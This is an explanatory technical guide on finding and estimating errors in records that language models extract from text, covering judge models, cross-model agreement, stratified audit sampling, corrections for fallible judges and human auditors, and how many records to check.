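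A lookup therefore needs at least two facts from the source text, one to find the entry and another to confirm it. A housing office might search for a resident by name and confirm the match by birth date, but Maria's notice gives no birth date. If the database and the text disagree, either may be wrong, so replacing the extracted value automatically could turn a faithful copy into an error.

### Token probabilities

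None of these programs analyzes the meaning of a sentence, so developers also use scores from language models. The score that takes the least extra computation is the probability that the extracting model gave each token as it wrote the record. In Zhang and colleagues' copying experiments, another token usually had nearly the same score as the wrong one, so a low probability for a digit in Maria's age would be a useful warning.

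The usual method takes the average of the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole output, which can hide one doubtful value among many certain ones. Suppose a record has 40 tokens. The model gave 39 of them a probability of 0.999, but gave one in Maria's age only 0.4. The average is

(39 × ln 0.999 + ln 0.4) / 40 ≈ −0.024

This corresponds to a typical probability of 0.976, so the record looks safe. The lowest probability in each field would show the problem.

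Low probabilities cause false alarms when a correct value can be written in several ways, because, as Goh and Mueller point out, the model divides the probability among them. A model may also give a high probability to a value from the wrong line. Some suppliers don't provide the probabilities. Goh and Mueller couldn't get them for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and for the models that did provide them, the method's success at detecting errors varied widely.

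### Judge models

A judge model assesses whether a record is correct. It needs to read both the record and the source text, but in principle it can detect all four kinds of error. *PromptPort* (Kotte, 2026) trained a small judge on about 249,000 labelled examples of camera details, such as lens and shutter speed, that six open models had extracted from descriptions of photographs. For each field, the system used the judge's scores to decide whether to keep the best model's value, replace it with another model's or leave the field empty.

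The system reached an F1 score of 0.890 when it had both the description and the output, but only 0.695 when it had the output alone. Tidying the format of the best single model's output, without a judge, gave 0.745, so a judge that couldn't see the description was worse than none. Even the full system introduced some errors. It replaced 23% of the values, and about one in eight replacements was wrong, so flagging a doubtful value for a person to check is safer than replacing it automatically.

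### How CONSTRUCT scores a record

Goh and Mueller's method, CONSTRUCT, needs no training. It sends five requests to a judge model at the same time:

- One asks for an argument that the record is wrong, followed by a score for the whole record.
- Two ask for a score for every field. One uses a scale from 0 to 100, and the other a choice of five phrases from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect".
- Two ask for a list of doubtful fields, followed by a score for the whole record. Each field on the list gets 0.1 and every other field gets 0.9.

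Each field receives four scores, which CONSTRUCT averages. Scoring the whole record is harder, because one wrong field makes the record wrong. For each of the two requests that score every field directly, CONSTRUCT combines the scores with a *harmonic mean*, the number of fields divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. It then averages the two results with the three whole-record scores.

In Goh and Mueller's example, an invoice dated 12 February 2024 records a payment of $1,530.00. The model extracted the amount as 1530.50 and the date as 31 February. CONSTRUCT scored the supplier's name at 0.99, the currency at 0.98, the amount at 0.16 and the date at 0.03. The ordinary average of these scores is

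(0.99 + 0.98 + 0.16 + 0.03) / 4 = 0.54

but the harmonic mean is

4 / (1/0.99 + 1/0.98 + 1/0.16 + 1/0.03) ≈ 0.10

CONSTRUCT's score for the whole record was 0.18. It is above 0.10 because the harmonic mean is only one part of the score. The difference between the ordinary average and the harmonic mean grows with the number of fields. If 19 fields score 0.99 and one scores 0.03, the ordinary average is 0.94 and the harmonic mean is 0.38.

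Simpler checks could catch the errors in this invoice without a judge model. Any date check would reject 31 February, and source matching would reject 1530.50, which appears nowhere in the text. Three other examples in the paper make a stronger case for a judge model, because source matching would have passed them. In one, a model recorded "us" as a location from the phrase "sell its stake in us", and CONSTRUCT scored that field at 0.19. In another, a model recorded "sex" as a person's sex from an announcement of a "sex education seminar", and the field scored 0.05. In the third, the model left out the company Crestview, and the field also scored 0.05.

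### How well the scores find errors

Goh and Mueller compared the methods by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong record scores lower than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5.

A high AUROC can still leave reviewers with a lot to read when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are wrong and the AUROC is 0.90. On average, a wrong record then scores lower than 90% of the 990 correct ones. The other 99 correct records score even lower, so a reviewer who starts with the lowest scores will see many of them first.

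For whole records, CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC on all four datasets and for all five extraction models. A single request to a judge did moderately well. For individual fields, a separate request per field worked better than one request for all fields, and CONSTRUCT beat both. Separate requests are slow and costly, and one company hit its supplier's usage limits with more than 50 fields. Removing any one of CONSTRUCT's five requests lowered the AUROC by 3% to 6%, and adding more requests raised it by less than 1%.

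The comparison was somewhat uneven because the ordinary judge was prompted to consider qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity, while CONSTRUCT's prompts were about wrong, missing and unverifiable values. Some of CONSTRUCT's lead may come from its better prompts, and a team can get that benefit just by rewriting its judge's prompt.

Goh and Mueller (2025), in *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, suggest that with such scores people need to review only 1% to 5% of cases. Whether this is enough depends on how accurate the extraction is. In their tests, 54% of GPT-5's personal-data records contained an error, so a team that corrected the 5% of records with the lowest scores would still have errors in at least 49% of them all.

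Tarannum and colleagues' address system shows the trade-off at a lower error rate. Its confidence score combines the results of the rules, agreement between two separate extractions and the rarity of the words. The last column of this table can be calculated from the other two figures in each row.

| Confidence | Share of records | Accuracy | Wrong per 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 78% | 99.9% | 8 |
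| 70–89% | 18% | 97.8% | 40 |
| Below 70% | 4% | 89.2% | 43 |

People who read only the records below 70% would read 4% of all records and find about half of the wrong ones. To find about nine in ten, they would have to read 22%.

A judge's mistakes also distort its estimates of other models' accuracy. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions to mark the answers of others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where it was mistaken. A team that uses a judge to estimate an error rate therefore has to correct for the judge's errors.

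### Agreement between models

A team can have a second model extract the record again without seeing the first result, instead of asking it to check that result. A program then compares the two records, and a person looks at the differences.

Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, tested majority voting among three models on 30 German outpatient reports about multiple sclerosis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3-mini each filled in 18 fields per report, and a value counted if at least two of them gave it. The models reached a majority on all but three of the 540 values. The majority answers differed from the reference in 36 cases, compared with 52 for the best single model.

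The researchers then examined the 36 differences and judged that only 8, or 1.48% of the values, were real errors. The others included dates that were less than a month out and answers that the doctor's letter could support. Neurologists who did the same task had a real error rate of about 2%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The error rate on new reports may be higher than 1.48%, because Poser and colleagues revised the prompt over nine rounds using the same 30 reports. All 8 real errors were in values that at least two models agreed on, so the vote reduced the number of errors but did not flag the ones that remained. Having a person check every value on which any model disagreed might have caught some of them.

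Reviews of this approach often give 94% as the best result. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, report that when GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted data from the same studies, 94% of the values on which they agreed were correct. Invented values fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%, so hardly any of the roughly 6% of agreed values that were wrong had been invented. The 94% excludes the values on which the models disagreed, which were probably harder to extract.

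Newer models have the same problem. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 fields from each of eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in children:

| | Gemini fully correct | Gemini incomplete or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 fully correct** | 315 | 13 |
| **GPT-5.2 incomplete or wrong** | 11 | 45 |

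GPT-5.2 fell short on 56 of the 384 fields and Gemini on 58. If their errors were independent, both would fall short on about

384 × (56/384) × (58/384) ≈ 8.5

fields, but both did so on 45. (The paper's summary says that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields, but its detailed results add up to 339.)

The two models gave the same answer in 342 fields, and 27 of those answers were incomplete. A person who read only the 42 disagreements would have missed all 27. The 342 fields exclude those that both models got completely wrong, so the person might have missed some of those too.

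Strict scoring explains part of the overlap. An answer that gave an average without the range counted as incomplete, and most of the errors were small omissions like this. Any mistake in the gold values would also have counted against both models.

In a much larger test of shared errors, Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using two of the best models therefore doesn't ensure that their errors are independent.

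In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. Voting can lower accuracy if most of the models are worse than the best one, though it helped Poser and colleagues, who used three leading models with similar error rates.

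Unlike a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test, an invented value can be almost anything, so two models that each invent a birth date for Maria will seldom invent the same one. A swap has fewer possible wrong values. The notice gives only two ages besides Daniel's, so two models that both give him someone else's age have about an even chance of agreeing. An omission has fewer still, since two models that both drop the "Jr." will write the same shortened name.

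Checking whether models agree works least well for swaps and omissions, which source matching also misses. Because of this overlap, Răduță and colleagues overstate how many errors the two checks catch together when they multiply the shares that each check misses.

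## Estimating the error rate of a running system

Some wrong records pass every automatic check, so people have to read approved records to find out how many. An *audit sample* is a random set of live records that people compare with the source texts.

Unlike a test suite, which is collected before the system goes into use, an audit sample contains documents the system has processed in use, in the proportions in which they arrive, including kinds that nobody thought to test. Nobody has to prepare gold values in advance, because the auditor reads each text after the model has processed it. But the result covers only the period from which the records came, so the team has to repeat the audit with fresh records.

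*Dementia-R1* (2026) describes a simple random audit of three clinical measures that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, extracted from patients' notes. In the larger of two rounds, experts checked 200 random notes for each measure and found 11 errors in 600 values. That is an error rate of 1.83%, with a 95% upper limit of about 3.0%. Each value came from a different note, so errors that cluster within a note couldn't distort this limit. Most of the errors were in scores on one standard test of mental function, so at least 3% of the scores checked for that test were wrong.

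### Why checking only flagged records misleads

In daily work, reviewers mostly read records that a check has flagged. The share of errors among those records is usually far higher than the system's overall error rate, and it gives no information about the unflagged records.

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a program to compare the claims in AI-written memos with company filings. People reviewed 200 claims that the program had marked as contradicted and agreed with it on 188 (94%). The marks were therefore fairly reliable, but this review doesn't show how many false claims the program missed.

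Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reading records in one group, however many, cannot set an upper limit on the number of errors outside it. Suppose two systems have identical flagged records, but the unflagged records are all right in one system and all wrong in the other. A reviewer who reads only the flagged records has no way to tell the systems apart.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in US food-aid payments. Even when AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 27, because the AI couldn't detect some kinds of error.

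Some researchers recommend reading only doubtful records. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to extract 3,942 experiments on recycling PET plastic from 561 papers, and GPT-OSS-120B to judge the records. They first tested the judge on 296 records from papers with hand-made gold values, and also ran a program that matched the records to those values. People read all 63 records that the judge or the program had flagged, and 49 of the 233 that both had accepted. All 49 were correct, and the researchers advise having people check only the records on which the judge and the program disagree.

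Even with 49 correct records, about a dozen of the 233 could still be wrong. The 49 also don't give an error rate for the 2,661 records the judge accepted in the full dataset, where it worked without the matching program because most of the papers had no gold values.

The share of records that a judge rejects is also a poor estimate of the error rate. The judge proposed corrections to 30.5% of the dataset, but when people examined 120 of these corrections, only 59 fixed a real mistake. Another 57 replaced one acceptable version with another, and 4 were wrong.

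### A worked audit

Suppose a system has processed 200,000 records and its checks have flagged 10,000 of them. Auditors draw 500 records at random from the flagged group and 1,500 from the rest:

| Group | Records | Audited | Found wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 190,000 | 1,500 | 3 | 0.2% | 380 |
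| All | 200,000 | 2,000 | 103 | 1.19% | 2,380 |

The *stratified estimate* multiplies each group's error rate by the group's share of all records and adds the results:

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 1.19%

Dividing 103 by 2,000 would give 5.15%, more than four times the correct estimate, because a quarter of the sample came from a group that makes up only 5% of the records. For this reason, Luo and colleagues kept flagged and random claims separate in one of their audits.

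Dividing the sample also makes the estimate more precise. Its typical error is

√(0.05² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 500 + 0.95² × 0.002 × 0.998 / 1,500) ≈ 0.14 percentage points

A plain random sample of 2,000 records would have a typical error of 0.24 points. Matching the stratified sample's precision would take about 5,900 random records.

If reviewers correct every flagged record, about 380 wrong records remain in the unflagged group. This estimate is rough because it is based on three errors. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% upper limit of 0.52% for the unflagged group's error rate, or about 980 wrong records. If the reviewers miss a tenth of the errors in the flagged group, another 200 remain.

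The same weighting raises the agreement rate that bin Javaid and colleagues report. People agreed with the study's judge on 96 of 112 records, or 85.7%, but 63 of those records had been flagged as doubtful, and all 16 disagreements were among those 63. If the judge was also right about the accepted records that nobody read, it was right about 280 of all 296 records, or 95%.

### Dividing the sample by confidence

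A team can also sort its records into bands by confidence score instead of using yes-or-no flags. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that the scores needn't be accurate. If a model reports 90% confidence in answers that are right only 60% of the time, the estimate is still sound, because the team measures each band's accuracy from human labels and uses the scores only for sorting. The scores are useful as long as the bands have different error rates.

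Choi and colleagues tested this on 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, of which GPT-5.5 got 80.54% right. They simulated 5,000 audits of each design and compared the estimates with the true figure. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when the labels were divided equally among the bands and 2.46 points when they were divided in proportion to the size of each band. GPT-5.5 had given most answers similar confidence, so the equal split put many labels in bands with few answers.

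Most of this improvement comes from avoiding a bad design. A plain random sample of 200, without bands, would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Proportional sampling by confidence made 200 labels as informative as about 250 random ones, which is a useful but much smaller gain.

Proportional sampling isn't always the best choice either. In the worked audit, it would have assigned only 100 of the 2,000 checks to flagged records, and the typical error would have risen from 0.14 to 0.22 points. The ideal number of checks for each group is proportional to

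share of all records × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))

For the worked audit, that means about 640 flagged and 1,360 unflagged records. The team doesn't know the error rates beforehand, but it can first check a few records from each group and then decide how to divide the remaining checks. Choi and colleagues used ten per band in the first stage, and give a formula that combines the results of both stages without bias.

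Scores can also set each item's chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing service Pinterest runs every day to estimate how often users see posts that break its rules. Posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to enter the sample. To compensate, a post with ten times the chance of selection gets a tenth of the weight in the estimate. In three policy areas, samples drawn using the risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn without them.

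Relying too heavily on the scores can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the scores narrowed the interval by 46%, but the most extreme setting made it 2.9 times as wide as the moderate one. Less accurate simulated scores also widened the interval, but the estimate stayed unbiased.

Weighting can't correct for records that had no chance of selection. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes an audit sample of 400 values about plants and animals, with extra cases from four risky fields. The researchers drew all 400 from values that the model had given high confidence, so the result can't cover values with medium or low confidence.

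### Correcting for a fallible judge

Having people read thousands of records is expensive, so a team may want a judge model to read them instead. The judge will approve some wrong records and reject some correct ones. If the team knows how often each happens, it can correct for both, using three quantities:

- q is the share of all records that the judge approves.
- s is the share of correct records that it approves.
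- a is the share of wrong records that it approves.

The approved records are a mixture of correct and wrong ones:

q = s × accuracy + a × (1 − accuracy)

Solving for the accuracy gives

accuracy = (q − a) / (s − a)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

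Suppose a judge produced the flags in the worked audit. It approved 95% of all records, 95.95% of the correct ones and 16% of the wrong ones. The formula gives

(0.95 − 0.16) / (0.9595 − 0.16) ≈ 0.988

The corrected error rate is 1.19%, as before. Without the correction, the error rate would appear to be 5%, the share of records that the judge rejected.

The result depends heavily on s, the share of correct records the judge approves. If s is actually 94.95%, one percentage point lower than assumed, the estimated error rate falls slightly below zero. If s is one point higher than assumed, the estimate is 2.4%. Measuring s to within one point either way takes about 1,500 human checks of correct records. The other measurement can also be unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human labels for measuring one of the judge's two error rates on a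 film dataset, and three of the four corrected estimates were below zero.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's usefulness. When 1% of records are wrong, a judge that approves everything is 99% accurate but finds no errors. Because it approves every correct record and every wrong one, s and a are both 100%, and the formula, which divides by their difference, divides by zero. A useful judge needs a large gap between s and a, because dividing by a small one magnifies every uncertainty in the measurements.

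Choi and colleagues tested whether using a model as a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Each of eight models judged the multiple-choice answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs. For each pair, they compared the number of human labels needed to measure s and a with the number needed to reach the same precision by checking random answers directly. The judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs, even though the comparison favoured the judges by assuming they could read an unlimited number of answers at no cost.

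Most judges approved nearly all the correct answers, but several also approved many wrong ones, which left a small gap between s and a. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, it was right 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B and saved about 31% of the labels. On a second set of questions, which included images, no pair saved any labels.

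These tests used multiple-choice questions, not extraction, and a good extraction system makes errors far less often than most of these models did. Rare errors make the correction less efficient, because nearly all the uncertainty then comes from s. By Choi and colleagues' formula, using the judge in the worked audit would require more than five times as many human labels as direct checking. To match direct checking, the judge would have to approve over 99.2% of correct records.

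A judge can be more useful as a supplement to a human audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes PPI++, a method that starts from the accuracy people find in a random sample and adjusts it slightly using the judge's verdicts. Suppose people find 98.9% of 1,000 records correct. The judge approves 95.5% of those records but only 95.0% of all 200,000, which suggests that the sample was a little easier than average. PPI++ therefore lowers the human estimate by a fraction of the 0.5-point difference. The best fraction for this judge is about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 98.8%. This estimate is about as precise as one from a human audit of 19% more records. If the judge's verdicts were uninformative, the fraction would be zero and the human estimate would not change.

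A correction is impossible if the judge never raises an alarm. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a food-ordering assistant with a built-in judge. In 100 test conversations, the system reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation had failed didn't use those notes. A team can find such a fault by planting a wrong record and checking whether the alarm reaches a person.

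### Mistakes by human auditors

The calculations so far treat the auditors' verdicts as correct, but auditors overlook errors too. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One reported defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 conversations on both lists. They disagreed on 8 conversations, and in 7 of those, one of them had missed a real defect.

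In two studies, reviewers missed most of the errors planted in AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors planted in AI ratings of teaching videos and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Checking an age against a notice is much easier than either task, so auditors of extracted records will probably do better. But they may pay less attention after seeing hundreds of correct records.

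If the auditors in the worked audit catch only three quarters of the errors, the estimate of 380 remaining wrong records rises to about 510, and the upper limit rises from 980 to about 1,300. False alarms inflate the estimate. If auditors wrongly reject one correct record in 1,000, they will report one or two false errors among the 1,500 unflagged records, and they reported only three errors there in total.

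A second person can quickly recheck those three records. Finding missed errors takes more work, because someone has to reread a random sample of the 1,497 records that the first auditor approved. Choi and colleagues point out that one verdict per record isn't enough to determine the true accuracy when nobody knows how often the auditors are wrong. Planting errors in the audit sample can show what share of errors the auditors catch, provided the planted errors resemble the real ones.

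Auditors should also work without seeing the flags. In the worked audit, an auditor who knows that a record is unflagged may read it less carefully, and the team would then underestimate the remaining errors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had people label the film data and other items on a form that showed the judge's verdict, and it acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with the judge.

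### Repeating the audit after a change

A new model version can be better on average and still make new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies *negative flips*, answers that were right under the old version and are wrong under the new one. For a database, a negative flip could mean that a supplier whose invoices were always copied correctly starts getting wrong payments.

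*What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) recommends rechecking a sample of earlier documents whenever the model changes, and labeling each record with the model that produced it. Without that label, a team that finds a fault in one version can't tell which records to extract again.

Comparing two separate audits can easily miss a change in the error rate. If the team repeats the worked audit after an update, it can reliably detect only a rise of about 0.6 percentage points or more, from 1.19% to roughly 1.8%. Dobi and colleagues can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the usual level, but their system uses a language model to label 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day in each policy area.

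Running both versions on the same texts and reading only the records that differ is more efficient. If the versions disagree on 600 of 20,000 texts, and auditors find that the new version corrected 70 wrong records and introduced errors into 40 correct ones, then it makes 30 fewer errors, an improvement of 0.15 percentage points. The auditors can skip the other 19,400 records because identical outputs are either both right or both wrong. This comparison doesn't measure the error rate of either version, so the team still needs a new audit.

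Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, argues that a change to the prompt, the schema, the software that reads scans or the flagging threshold, as well as to the model, should trigger a new evaluation. A new judge needs fresh measurements of s and a. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judged how relevant search results were. After Gemini 2.5 Flash was replaced with version 3.5, the newer model lost an earlier ability at a rate of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

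Between audits, a team can watch the share of flagged records, though Lonkar warns that figures obtained without human labels can't establish accuracy. Suppose the judge in the worked audit starts to flag 6% of records instead of 5%. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, the system's error rate has doubled to 2.4%. But the flagged share would also rise to 6% if a new invoice layout caused the judge to reject one more correct record in every hundred.

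Some teams will prefer to check a few records every week and stop as soon as the results look bad. This requires a statistical test that stays valid when the results are checked repeatedly, like the one Zhou and colleagues use for adaptive audits.

### How many records to check

The right sample size depends on what a wrong record costs. Lonkar gives a rule for when a person should review a record. Let p be the probability that the record is wrong, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and r the probability that the record is still wrong afterwards. Review is worthwhile if

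p × L > c + r × L

Suppose a review costs $1 and removes three quarters of the errors, so r is a quarter of p. In the worked audit, reviewing every flagged record pays if an error costs more than about $7. An estimated 0.2% of the unflagged records are wrong, so reviewing all of those pays only if an error costs more than about $670. But the true rate could be as high as 0.52%, which would lower that threshold to about $260. The audit is therefore large enough to conclude that reviewing all the unflagged records doesn't pay if an error costs $100, but too small to determine whether it pays if an error costs $500.

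The same rule gives the number of records a team needs to audit before it can safely leave a group of records unreviewed. The table shows the error rate above which reviewing every record would be worthwhile, and how many records the team must check without finding an error to get a 95% upper limit equal to that rate.

| Cost of one error | Reviewing everything pays above | Error-free records needed |
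|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.7% | 110 |
| $500 | 0.27% | 1,120 |
| $5,000 | 0.027% | 11,200 |

The number of records to audit rises in proportion to the cost of an error. At $1 per record, each of these audits costs a little more than twice as much as one error. This is cheap for a system that processes 200,000 records, but a team with 5,000 records and a possible loss of $5,000 per error should review them all. The numbers in the table are minimums because they assume the audit finds no errors.

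Different fields in the same record can need different sample sizes. Lonkar sorts fields into five classes, from cosmetic to legally critical, and notes that a field's class depends on its use. A date may matter much more when it sets a filing deadline than when it appears in a search index. An auditor could therefore check the payment amount on 11,200 invoices and the supplier's postcode on only 110 of them.
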